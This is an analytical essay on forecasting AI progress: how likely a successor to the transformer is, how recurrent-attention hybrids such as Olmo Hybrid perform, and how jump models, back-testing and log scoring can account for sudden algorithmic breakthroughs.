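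λ^(k − 1/2) × e^(−λT)

Averaging e^(−λt) over these weights gives

chance of no shift in t years = (T / (T + t))^(k + 1/2)

For T = 14 and t = 5, the fraction is 14/19, or 0.737. If the past shifts are deep convolutional networks (the image-recognition designs that took over after AlexNet in 2012), the transformer and reasoning training, the chance of at least one more shift in five years is 1 − 0.737^3.5 = 66%. If only the transformer counts, the chance is 1 − 0.737^1.5 = 37%.

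The rate is very uncertain. With three shifts, the middle 90% of the weight covers rates from one shift every two years to one every 13 years. With one shift, it covers rates from one every four years to one every 80 years.

### Why the list matters most

| What counts as a shift | Count | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing since 2012 | 0 | 14% |
| The transformer | 1 | 37% |
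| The transformer and reasoning training | 2 | 53% |
| Those two and deep convolutional networks | 3 | 66% |
| Those three, mixture of experts, the Chinchilla rule and large-scale pretraining | 6 | 86% |

The choice of prior matters much less. If all rates start with equal weight, 37% becomes 46% and 66% becomes 71%.

The lists also give probabilities for different kinds of advance. The longest list implies that another advance like the Chinchilla rule is very likely, but that tells us little about whether the transformer will be replaced. Reasoning training changed how developers train transformers but left the network almost unchanged. Deep convolutional networks replaced older methods in image recognition, not in language modelling. The transformer is the only item on these lists that replaced the leading design for language models, so 37% is the most relevant starting point for a successor.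 That figure isn't the probability of a tenfold breakthrough, since Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the transformer itself was only 7.2x.

Starting the window with AlexNet biases the estimate upward, because forecasters chose 2012 for the shift that happened that year. Leaving AlexNet out reduces the count from three to two and the probability from 66% to 53%. If the window instead starts after the previous landmark, the LSTM of 1997, it contains three shifts in 29 years, which gives 43%.

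The bias is worse for a short window. Someone who starts in 2017 and counts the transformer gets one shift in nine years and a probability of 48%. Leaving out the transformer reduces the count to zero and the probability to 20%. The 37% figure avoids most of this problem because its window doesn't open with the transformer, but it still depends on the starting year. Counting one shift since 1997, for example, gives 21%.

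The end of the window has a smaller bias in the other direction. Researchers may take years to recognise a shift, so a list made in 2026 could miss something important from 2025. The rate may also have changed since 2012, because far more people now work on AI.

### Recurrent layers next to attention

The strongest challengers are recurrent networks redesigned so that chips can train them in parallel. Unlike attention, a recurrent layer does not need computation that grows with the square of the text's length. *Mamba-3* (2026) sorts the modern versions into three families: state-space models, which use ideas from signal processing; linear attention, which simplifies attention so that a fixed-size memory can replace the full history; and test-time training, in which the model learns its memory as it processes the text.

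The best like-for-like test comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced three of every four attention layers in Ai2's 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet, which stores its memory as a table of numbers. For each token, the layer shrinks every number in the table slightly, weakens or reverses what it had stored under a similar key, writes a new value there, then reads from the table. For a text of 32,000 tokens, the table takes about 1 MiB per layer, compared with 512 MiB for ordinary attention.

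The hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer training tokens, a gain of about 1.5x. It reached the same score on the knowledge test MMLU with 49% fewer, a gain of about 2x. The two models trained at nearly the same speed and had nearly the same number of parameters, so needing fewer tokens also meant needing less compute. But each figure comes from a single pair of large runs with a few small differences in settings.

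To see how the gain changes with scale, Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers, pure recurrent models and hybrids at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They found no statistically clear difference between the designs in how fast loss falls with scale. With the exponent set to 0.22 for all designs, the coefficient of the data term in the loss formula was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. At any scale, the hybrid therefore needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8 times fewer tokens to cut the part of the loss that more data can remove to the same level.

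The hybrid's projected gain for a fixed target loss rises from 1.3x at 1 billion parameters to 1.7x at 7 billion and 1.9x at 70 billion, so its growth is already slowing. The gap between the LSTM and the transformer, by contrast, kept widening because their fitted curves had different exponents. The hybrid looks more like one of the better refinements of the transformer than like another advance as large as the transformer itself.

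Merrill and colleagues suggest a reason. They describe language modelling as a great many separate tasks, each of which a model learns after seeing enough examples. A design that can express more kinds of computation learns some tasks from fewer examples, which lowers the loss by a constant factor without changing the exponent. If this is right, other designs that succeed by being more expressive should also bring constant gains. However, the theory did not predict one of their results. Removing the feature that lets the layer reverse stored values should make it less expressive, but doing so barely changed how the hybrid scaled.

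### Why attention stays

The fully recurrent version of the same design did almost as well as the hybrid. At 1 billion parameters, its error on a set of easy benchmark tasks was 0.677 bits per byte, compared with 0.669 for the hybrid and 0.682 for the transformer (lower is better). But the fixed-size summary in recurrent models still loses exact details. On a test of recalling bits from earlier in the text, the fully recurrent model's accuracy fell to 68% with 128 bits, while the hybrid made no mistakes.

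The same weakness shows in ordinary text. Ai2 found that the hybrid's advantage is largest on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on words that require keeping track of what is going on, such as pronouns. The advantage almost disappears on words that repeat earlier text, where attention can look up the answer.

Beck and colleagues' xLSTM, which has no attention layers, beat a transformer. Attention could therefore still be replaced entirely, but a designer who can mix attention and recurrent layers has little reason to give up attention.

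The choice of recurrent layer matters too. A hybrid of attention and Mamba-2, a state-space design from 2024, did worse than the transformer at 1 billion parameters (0.698 bits per byte). At 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-2's successor, Mamba-3, is about 1.8 points ahead of its nearest rival among designs that avoid attention's quadratic scaling, according to *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025). That comparison leaves out the transformer, so it doesn't show whether Mamba-3 could replace it. Mamba-3's retrieval also gets worse on very long, unstructured texts.

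Several companies have adopted hybrids anyway. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, by Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo Hybrid, lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4. Lambert reports that after the training stages that follow pretraining, Olmo Hybrid was better than Olmo 3 on knowledge and worse on extended reasoning. Open-source software for running such models was slow and numerically unstable, and the workarounds made reinforcement learning more expensive for the hybrid than for the transformer. He expected the software to take three to six months to fix.

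### Diffusion and memory designs

A diffusion language model starts with a blank or scrambled passage and fills it in over several steps, working on many words at once instead of writing from left to right. Developers mostly advertise faster writing, which saves computation when people use the model but does not lower training compute. Most of these models still use transformer layers, so diffusion changes the network's task more than its architecture.

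Memory and continual-learning designs address a different limitation, which is that today's models stop learning when training ends, apart from what they pick up from the text they are reading. In test-time training designs, a layer's memory is a small model that keeps updating as it reads. Developers can replace some of a transformer's attention layers with such layers, as Ai2 did with Gated DeltaNet, so a successful version would probably be another hybrid. A system that kept changing its main parameters for months would be a larger break from the transformer, but nobody has shown one that matches leading models.

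| Challenger | Relation to the transformer | Largest gain in a like-for-like training test |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Absorbed, with one attention layer in four | 1.5x on loss, 2x on MMLU, at 7 billion parameters |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | Would replace attention | Slightly lower error at 1 billion parameters |
| xLSTM | Would replace attention | Lower loss at every budget up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP |
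| Mamba-2 hybrid | Absorbed | Gains at most small sizes, a loss at 1 billion parameters |
| Diffusion language models | Usually keep transformer layers | None established |
| Memory and continual learning | Probably absorbed as new layers | None established |

These results are a reason to put the chance that attention is fully replaced in the next five years below 37%. A mixed design is much more likely to lead, since several companies have already released one. None of the measured gains is close to 10x.

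### Reasons to expect a new paradigm

Some researchers expect a deeper change than a new kind of layer. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. In his view, text leaves out most of what a small child learns by watching and handling objects, and a system that predicts the next word has no model of the world that it can use to plan. He wants systems to learn from video by predicting an abstract summary of what happens next, leaving out unpredictable details. This is mainly a proposal about training, and researchers have built versions of it from transformer layers, so he could be right about language models even if the transformer survives.

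Steven Byrnes expects a successor that learns more like the brain. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he writes that, unlike a language model, it would not get its abilities from training data. An efficient version would also need very little compute to go from a random starting point to general intelligence, so developers could test and improve it much faster than a language model. Slow growth in compute spread the transformer's advantage over years, but it would not do so for this approach.

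The past count is weak evidence about Byrnes's scenario, because all the shifts on the list needed large datasets. None of the many groups with modest budgets has found a method that needs so little compute, which may count against the scenario, but an idea that takes little compute to test can still be hard to think of. The transformer itself needed only eight chips, and people may not be running the tests that would reveal a brain-like method.

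Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes a more conventional prediction from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expects another architecture to bring as large a gain as the transformer brought over the LSTM. Altman gives no date or probability.

### Reasons to expect small steps

Others think that improvements to the present design will keep accumulating and that no single replacement is necessary. They argue that even the transformer was less abrupt than it looks, since it built on existing ideas such as attention, and researchers had already shown in 2017 that an LSTM's loss falls predictably as the model grows. They think another architecture might change the slope of the trend without causing a visible jump. They also say that existing methods keep passing tests designed to require a new idea.

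Critics reply that a computer can check the answers to those tests, and current training works best on tasks of that kind. Tests that would be harder for language models, such as playing unfamiliar video games or completing freelance jobs, are also harder to build, so success on existing benchmarks may be weak evidence of how models would do on these harder tests.

Critics also point out that new technologies often come from a different line of work, as the car did not come from improving horses. But early cars were only slightly better than horses for most purposes, so performance rose gradually even though the design changed completely. Buyers tend to switch when a new technology becomes marginally better than the old one, so the change doesn't show up as a jump in the performance record.

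The same reasoning supports a middle view, in which a new idea first appears in a poor version and then improves in steps, as recurrent layers did. The state-space model S4 performed well on several tasks in 2022. According to Interconnects, Mamba and Striped Hyena caused excitement in December 2023 but were hard to train and weakened as developers scaled them up. Better layers and the right proportion of attention produced the 1.5x to 2x gain of 2026, which was measured at 7 billion parameters about four years after S4.

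A successor that starts out worse than the transformer could still bring abrupt progress later. If a new method attracts little money until it overtakes the old one, the fast improvement that usually follows an invention could come in the year or two after that. The hybrids have not improved this way so far, although their software is still immature.

The cost of large training runs also slows the transformer's replacement, as Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, argued in a podcast episode (Potts, 2022). Developers who plan a very large model years ahead avoid risky changes, he said, and chip makers then design hardware around the transformer, which makes alternatives even harder to try. Automated research may reduce developers' caution by making small tests cheap, but the agents doing it cannot change the hardware.

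### Stated probabilities

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI. They might have been thinking of new training methods as much as new architectures, so the result isn't a forecast that the transformer will be replaced.

A commenter in an online discussion of AI timelines, writing after reasoning models appeared, gives about a 10% chance that a breakthrough takes AI from well below "very powerful" to that level within a month. The commenter gives about 40%, with much less confidence, to very powerful AI arriving while methods invented within the previous year are making progress substantially faster. The commenter thinks most breakthroughs are incremental and notes that OpenAI had a prototype of reasoning training by November 2023,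 ten months before o1. Both figures are conditional on very powerful AI being built, so they aren't chances per year.

Prediction markets address architecture more directly, but their probabilities depend heavily on definitions. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% in February 2026. It defines a transformer as any model that mixes information between words mostly with attention, including linear attention. Since *Mamba-3* places Gated DeltaNet's ancestors in the linear-attention family, a model like Olmo Hybrid might count as a transformer, while a hybrid with mostly Mamba layers might not.

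Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* requires a design that is both meaningfully different from the transformer and significantly better in some important respect. Diffusion language models and major fusions of the transformer with other components can qualify, but mixture of experts can't. The price was 46% in August 2025, when almost nobody had traded. By spring 2026 someone was buying at 22%, and one estimate in the comments was 35%. One argument for a higher price was the claim that Nvidia's Nemotron-H matches transformers with about three times the throughput after replacing 92% of its attention layers, but that mainly concerns running costs.

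Lambert puts the chance that at least one of the three leading closed model families already uses recurrent layers at "around a coin flip", though he calls this a total guess. If one does, part of the shift away from the transformer has already happened without outsiders seeing a jump.

### The wager on 1 January 2027

Rush has a public bet with Jonathan Frankle, then a Harvard professor and chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still holds the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, and Rush wins otherwise.

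Rush took his side of the bet partly because of S4 and partly because he was optimistic that a small lab could still invent something radically new. He had also reviewed the transformer's first five years and found almost no important change to its core. Even so, he said in October 2022 that he expected to lose. Frankle had argued on a Weights & Biases podcast that transformers would remain the standard choice for the foreseeable future.

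| Forecast that transformers still lead | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| will_aldred and elifland's question on Metaculus, 13 forecasters | October 2024 | 72% |
| Metaculus, 16 forecasters | February 2025 | 90% |
| Metaculus, 19 forecasters | November 2025 | 98% |
| Manifold, play money | April 2026 | 64% |

The last two forecasts are far apart for two versions of the same proposition. Neither group of forecasters is big, and traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* disagree about what counts as a transformer. One trader reports asking Rush about mixtures of experts and being told that such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are. Another asked about hybrids and got only a fellow trader's opinion. Rush told Potts he wasn't sure whether diffusion models built from transformer blocks count.

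Frankle will very probably win. Less than three months remain, and the hybrids keep attention and most of the transformer's other parts, so most people would call them "Transformer-like". Rush's best argument would be that a model whose layers are three-quarters recurrent is no longer a transformer, but that model would also have to lead on most benchmarks. The leading companies keep their designs secret, so there would probably be a dispute only if one of them revealed before January that its best model is such a hybrid.

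## Putting breakthroughs into a numerical forecast

Most numerical forecasts of AI extend a past trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, argues that this assumes continuity and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise describes sudden large improvements in algorithms as rare but possible, and hard to predict by extending past trends. Although nobody can date the next breakthrough, a forecaster can allow for one with a jump model, which adds randomly timed breakthroughs to a steady rate of improvement.

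### Splitting the trend

The forecaster begins with the whole past trend and subtracts the part that past breakthroughs supplied. Let g be the trend's log gain per year, λ the average number of breakthroughs a year and m the average log gain of one breakthrough. The steady part is

s = g − λm

and after T years

total log gain = sT + the log gains of the breakthroughs that arrived

Suppose the trend, including breakthroughs, is 3x a year, and 10x breakthroughs arrive at random, on average 0.1 a year. In base-10 logs, the trend g is 0.477 and the breakthrough size m is 1, so the steady part s is 0.477 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.377, or about 2.4x a year. If the transformer is the only breakthrough since 2012, the Jeffreys prior gives an average rate of 1.5/14 = 0.107 a year, close to the 0.1 used here. Counting reasoning training as well gives 0.18, so the table also shows a rate of 0.2, which lowers the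 steady part to 1.9x a year.

| Breakthroughs in five years | Chance at 0.1 a year | Total gain | Chance at 0.2 a year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 77x | 37% | 24x |
| One | 30% | 770x | 37% | 243x |
| Two or more | 9% | 7,700x or more | 26% | 2,430x or more |

A smooth forecast of 3x a year gives a 243x gain over five years. If the forecast instead includes 10x breakthroughs at an average rate of 0.1 a year, the median drops to 77x, because a forecaster who attributes part of the past trend to breakthroughs should expect slower progress when none arrives. Very large gains also become more likely, with a 9% chance of at least 7,700x. At 0.2 breakthroughs a year, the median returns to 243x because five years bring one breakthrough on average. There is more than a one-third chance of a gain of only 24x, and more than a one-quarter chance of at least 2,430x.

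The amount to subtract from a trend for past breakthroughs is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360x gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1x a year. Replacing the LSTM contributed a factor of 352, and without it the gain is only 1.2x a year. Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000x gain over about ten years, including a factor of 7.2 from the transformer, which leaves 2.2x a year for everything else. A trend measured over years with no breakthrough, such as Patel and Han's series of recipes from 2019 to 2025, needs no subtraction.

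The arrival rate and the size must also describe the same kind of event. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists four landmark discoveries behind modern language models since 2010: modern deep learning, the transformer, training on human feedback, and chain of thought. Four in 16 years is 0.25 a year. If each made training 10x more efficient, they would account for more than half of a trend of 3x a year. But training on human feedback mainly made models better at following instructions and saved little compute, so this list suits a forecast of new abilities better than one of efficiency.

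### Sizes, delays and a ceiling

Real breakthroughs would vary in size, and a simple way to model this is to replace the fixed 10x gain with a Pareto distribution that starts at 10x. With a tail index of 2, one breakthrough in a hundred is worth 100x or more, and the average base-10 log gain rises from 1 to 1.22. The forecaster then has to subtract more from the overall trend to account for breakthroughs, so steady progress falls to 2.3x a year, and five years without a breakthrough bring 60x instead of 77x.

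Delays matter most for breakthroughs late in the forecast period. Suppose one appears halfway through year four, and adoption then takes three years to rise from 10% to 90% along the logistic curve. Adoption reaches its midpoint at the end of year five, so by then the breakthrough has delivered half its log gain, or 3.2x. The five-year total is 77 × 3.2 ≈ 243x instead of 770x, which happens to equal the smooth forecast. Most of the remaining 3.2x arrives in years six and seven. If every developer instead waited exactly three years and then switched at once, the breakthrough would add nothing until the middle of year seven.

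When adoption is delayed, some of the gains during the forecast come from breakthroughs made before it began. Suppose that adoption proceeds evenly over three years and breakthroughs arrive at 0.1 a year. They then add half an order of magnitude over five years on average, as they would with no delay, but nearly a third of that comes from inventions made in the three years before the start. A simulation that begins with no inventions awaiting adoption would underestimate the typical total by a factor of 1.4. Many of these inventions are already published, so forecasters can look for them instead of simulating them at random.

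Efficiency gains can't continue forever, so the model also needs a ceiling on the total. The ceiling could be based on the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, for which Epoch AI's review of AI timeline models gives a low-end estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP. If a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP produced a model with human abilities, and no method could learn more efficiently than a brain, the ceiling on further gains would be 1,000x. Both assumptions are uncertain. Evolution did not design the brain to save FLOP, so a ceiling of 10,000x or more is also defensible. In the example with 0.1 breakthroughs a year, a 10,000x ceiling lowers the 99th percentile from 77,000x to 10,000x and leaves the results up to the 98th percentile unchanged.

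### Reading off percentiles

The model in the first table has only a few possible outcomes, so its percentiles jump from 77x to 770x. It also fixes the steady rate, although nobody knows the real rate. A more realistic version draws the steady rate at random once for each simulated future and keeps it for all five years. In the next table, the 80% interval for the steady rate is 2.2x to 4.0x a year, a factor of 1.34 on either side of the central value. Each breakthrough gives an immediate gain of exactly 10x, and there is no ceiling.

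| Five-year gain | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth trend of 3x a year | 56x | 243x | 1,060x |
| 0.1 breakthroughs a year | 25x | 180x | 3,500x |
| 0.2 breakthroughs a year | 12x | 180x | 7,700x |

The average log gain is the same in all three rows. Doubling the arrival rate barely moves the median but widens the range in both directions, and the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th grows from 19 to more than 600. The arrival rate therefore matters little to someone who plans only around the median, but it matters to a regulator who sets a compute threshold or a company worried about a rival's sudden lead.

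### Other ways to represent the same uncertainty

A simpler approach is to widen the range of the growth rate and leave out jumps. A lognormal distribution for the yearly rate, with a median of 3x and an 80% interval of 2.0x to 4.6x, gives the five-year log gain the same average and standard deviation as the first jump model, which has a fixed steady rate and 0.1 breakthroughs a year. But its tail is thinner, with a 1.7% chance of a five-year gain of at least 7,700x, compared with 9% in the jump model. The match also holds only at five years, because the spread from an uncertain rate grows in proportion to time, while the spread from random jumps grows with the square root of time. The lognormal version has less than half the spread of the jump model over one year and 1.4 times as much over ten. It is a reasonable shortcut for forecasting a single date but would be a poor basis for a whole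 timeline.

Finance has a standard model that combines steady change with jumps. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, observed that stock prices show far more extreme movements than the usual bell-curve model allows. He treated ordinary news as small continuous fluctuations and important news as randomly timed jumps. The price after t years, relative to the price today, is

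exp[(α − σ²/2 − λk)t + σZ(t)] × Y(n)

where α is the expected return, σ the size of the ordinary fluctuations, Z(t) a random quantity with a bell-curve distribution and variance t, and Y(n) the product of the n jumps so far. The average proportional change from a jump is k, so a tenfold jump has k = 9.

Merton's λk keeps the average price on trend, while λm keeps the average logarithm on trend. λk suits stocks because investors earn the average. For AI efficiency, at 0.1 breakthroughs a year, λk takes 0.9 off a yearly growth rate of ln 3 = 1.10, leaving steady growth of 1.2x a year. At 0.2 breakthroughs a year it takes off 1.8, so efficiency would halve in every year without a breakthrough, which is absurd. Researchers fit algorithmic progress on a log scale, so λm is the right correction.

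Merton's ordinary fluctuations also suit stocks better than AI. In his model, fluctuations are independent from year to year, so errors partly cancel. But a forecaster who has misjudged the rate of algorithmic progress is likely to be wrong in the same direction every year. A jump model for AI therefore needs an uncertain rate, either instead of the fluctuations or in addition to them.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, apply random jumps directly to AI. In their model, each improvement multiplies software quality, and improvements arrive faster as quality rises because better AI does more of the research. Whatever the size of the improvements, they set the initial average log gain per month to the equivalent of one doubling every 4.5 months. If every improvement raises quality by 1%, software quality first doubles after 4.0 months on average, sooner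 than 4.5 months because the pace accelerates. If every improvement is tenfold, the first doubling takes 15 months on average because nothing changes until the first breakthrough arrives.

They also find that a fixed delay between an improvement and its use keeps growth in the model from reaching infinity in finite time. They present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, and the numbers depend heavily on the assumption that improvements arrive independently.

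In a scenario mixture, the forecaster describes a few possible futures and assigns a probability to each. This gives more freedom than a jump model that adds 10x and returns to the old trend, because the rate of progress can also change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that progress on many partly independent subproblems tends to be smooth, but that a large enough paradigm shift could create a new set of subproblems with a different rate of progress. In a mixture, one scenario could continue at 3x a year for five years, giving 243x, while another switches to 10x a year after year two, giving 9,000x.

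The weakness of a mixture is that its weights depend entirely on the forecaster's judgement. The method of combining forecasts also matters, especially for rare events. If one forecaster gives a tenfold breakthrough a 1% chance and another gives it 30%, the average of the probabilities is 15.5%, but the geometric average of the odds, another common method, gives 6%. Epoch AI found that its combined timelines were sensitive to the weights of the different models and even more sensitive to the averaging method.

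### AI forecasts with an explicit breakthrough term

The Median Group, a research organisation, built an insight-based model to forecast when transformative or general AI will arrive. According to Epoch AI's review, the group counted insights at least as significant as the LSTM, fitted a straight line to the count since 1945, and put a probability distribution on the share of necessary insights already found. The version in the review gives a 4% chance of such AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median arrival date after the year 3000.

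That median depends almost entirely on the distribution's tail. If the ratio of insights needed to insights found so far has a Pareto distribution, and the count keeps rising in a straight line from 1945, a tail index of about 0.23 reproduces the 15% chance by 2100 and puts the median around the year 3500. The model is therefore of some use for forecasting the next few decades but very little use for the long run. Epoch AI's staff gave it 3% of the total weight across five models. The straight line could also be too steep, because the easiest insights may already have been found, or too shallow, because more researchers may speed up the search.

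*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) uses a distribution of arrival dates for transformative AI in an economic model of interest rates. Maresca assumes that transformative AI requires n breakthroughs and that each month offers one chance of achieving the next. Both n and the monthly probability of success are uncertain, which produces a negative beta-binomial distribution. He cuts the distribution off after 60 years and assigns the remaining probability to "never". Each year that passes without transformative AI, that year's probability is spread over the later years and "never".

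The model is easy to use because people can enter their own beliefs about how many breakthroughs remain and how hard they are. But Maresca chose the parameters to match existing forecasts from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and from Metaculus, so the breakthroughs smooth those forecasts without adding evidence. The households in his model also learn only from whether the final goal has arrived. He suggests extending the model so that they update on each breakthrough, which would make it easier to test.

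### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count past breakthroughs twice by adding future breakthroughs to the fitted trend of 3x a year, which already includes the transformer. Adding 0.1 breakthroughs a year raises the average log gain to the equivalent of 3.8x a year, and adding 0.2 raises it to the equivalent of 4.8x. A forecaster can detect this error by running the model over the past. If the simulated histories improve faster on average than the measured one, the forecaster has not subtracted past breakthroughs from the trend. Leaving out inventions still awaiting adoption makes the simulated histories improve too slowly.

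Treating each year's rate as an independent draw makes a forecast's range too narrow. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives an 80% interval of 2x to 50x for the yearly rate. If the rate is unknown but constant, the 80% interval for five years of progress is 32x to 310 million x. If a simulation draws a new rate every year, high and low years cancel and the interval shrinks to between 2,700x and 3.7 million x. A simulation has this problem if its range narrows, relative to the total log gain, as the forecast gets longer. Published estimates of the yearly rate run from about 1.1x to 300x, and this uncertainty does not average out.

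The arrival rate of breakthroughs is also uncertain. The earlier calculation, which used the Jeffreys prior and one shift in 14 years, gives a 63% chance of no breakthrough in the next five years, 25% of exactly one and 12% of two or more. A fixed rate of 0.1 per year gives 61%, 30% and 9%. Accounting for uncertainty about the rate barely changes the chance of no breakthrough but raises the chance of two or more.

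Some forecasts report an average where readers expect a typical outcome. In the first jump model, with 0.1 breakthroughs a year, the average five-year gain is 6,900x, which is about 90 times the median and higher than 91% of the outcomes. If a forecast's headline figure is near its own 90th percentile, the forecaster has probably made this mistake. Averaging the logs of the gains and converting back gives 243x, which is much less misleading.

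The probability of three or more breakthroughs in five years is 1.4%, yet those outcomes account for 88% of the 6,900x average. Capping the total at 10,000x lowers the average to about 1,000x and leaves the median unchanged. If breakthrough sizes have a Pareto tail with an index of 1 or less, the simulated average changes a lot from run to run, while the median barely changes.

Mean waiting times can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues show that if the exponent governing the feedback from better software to faster research is uncertain and could be very close to the threshold for runaway growth, the mean waiting time is infinite. Yet runaway growth is certain in their model whenever the exponent is above the threshold. Saying "the expected date is never" would be mathematically correct but would mislead almost everyone.

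The last error is to assume, when forecasting efficiency, that compute will keep growing at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues based their reconstruction on compute for notable models growing 4.1x a year, and much of the gain depends on that growth. Suppose half of the steady log gain in the example comes from methods that help more at larger scale, and compute growth falls from fivefold to twofold a year. That half then shrinks by 57%, in proportion to the logarithm of compute growth. The steady part drops from 2.4x to 1.9x a year, and the five-year gain without a breakthrough from 77x to 22x.

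Forecasters who multiply a compute forecast by an algorithmic forecast usually treat the two as separate. If both slow together, progress in the worst cases will be slower than either forecast suggests. A quick way to check whether a model links the two is to set compute growth to zero and see whether the algorithmic forecast changes. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation in which compute growth can slow as developers run into limits on chips, investment and energy. The simulation mainly forecasts when AI will automate coding and research, and its published description includes no separate term for breakthroughs.

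### Testing a forecast on the past

Back-testing means making a forecast using only the information available at an earlier date, then comparing it with what followed. Starting at the end of 2016 is a demanding test because the transformer appeared six months later. The LSTM was then 19 years old and no newer design had replaced it, although it had led language modelling for only the last few of those years. From that record, the Jeffreys calculation gives a 15% chance of a replacement by the end of 2023, and starting the count later gives a higher chance. This forecast would have treated a replacement as unlikely but possible, whereas a smooth forecast with no allowance for one would have left it out.

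The result depends on how the forecaster measures the outcome. If the transformer was worth 7.2x, as Ho and colleagues estimated, no tenfold breakthrough occurred and the jump model has no advantage. If it was worth 352x at 2023 compute, the model allowed for the most important event of the period. Hindsight is also hard to remove, because anyone who chooses a rate of 0.1 a year in 2026 already knows about the transformer. A good result for 2016 with that rate therefore proves little.

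A forecast that starts at the end of 2023 and counts the transformer as one shift in 11 years gives a 30% chance of another by the end of 2026. Reasoning models arrived in that time, but their gain is about 10x only if longer thinking counts towards it, so whether another shift has happened depends on how a shift is defined. The forecaster should write down the benchmark, the compute scale and the allowed thinking time before looking at the outcome.

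According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff originally predicted general AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than the model assumed, and with updated inputs it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The date moved because the growth rates were wrong, and adding a term for jumps would not have corrected them. Back-tests should therefore check the trend and the jumps separately.

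### Scoring the whole range

A forecast that gives 61% to one outcome and 9% to another has to be scored on those probabilities, rather than marked right or wrong. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who gave the outcome no chance gets minus infinity. The table gives this score for the smooth forecast and for the jump forecast with 0.1 breakthroughs a year, both with an uncertain steady rate.

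| Five-year gain | Smooth: probability | Smooth: score | Jump: probability | Jump: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100x | 22% | −1.51 | 37% | −1.00 |
| 100x to 1,000x | 67% | −0.40 | 41% | −0.89 |
| Above 1,000x | 11% | −2.21 | 22% | −1.52 |

The smooth forecast scores better than the jump forecast if the outcome is in the middle of the range, and worse if it is at either end. If the jump model is exactly right, its log score (using natural logs) is higher by 0.14 on average in each five-year period. Odds of 20 to 1 in its favour correspond to a total lead of 3.0, which would take about 21 periods, or more than a century, to build up.

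Forecasters can shorten this by scoring finer bands, shorter periods and several fields at once, such as language, images and speech. Each addition helps less than it seems to, because a breakthrough like the transformer affects all of those fields within a few years. With a sound practical test, forecasters can detect a badly wrong trend or a range that is far too narrow, but they can't determine whether the arrival rate is 0.1 or 0.05.

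### What ten calm years would show

If tenfold breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of a decade without one is 37%. At 0.05 a year it is 61%, so such a decade favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.6. It favours a forecast that rules out breakthroughs over the jump model at 0.1 a year by a factor of 2.7, and it would take 30 years without a breakthrough for that factor to reach 20.

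The forecaster should still lower the rate. Suppose someone starts with an average rate of 0.1 breakthroughs a year and holds that belief as weakly as if it rested on ten years of observation (an exponential prior with a mean of 0.1). After ten years without a breakthrough, the average rate falls to 0.05, and the chance of a breakthrough in the next five years falls from 33% to 20%. Tom Davidson's work on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy follows the same logic. He weighted several probability distributions for how much effort general AI would take, then adjusted the weights according to how well each distribution predicted that no one would build it by the end of 2020.

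Merton described traders who take calm periods as proof that they can ignore jumps. They sell options at prices that leave jumps out, earn a little more than expected most of the time, and then lose heavily when a jump comes. On average, the losses cancel the extra earnings. He added that using a larger ordinary variance in the standard formula would not, in general, have protected them. Similarly, a forecaster who leaves out breakthroughs scores slightly better in most periods and very badly when a large invention arrives.
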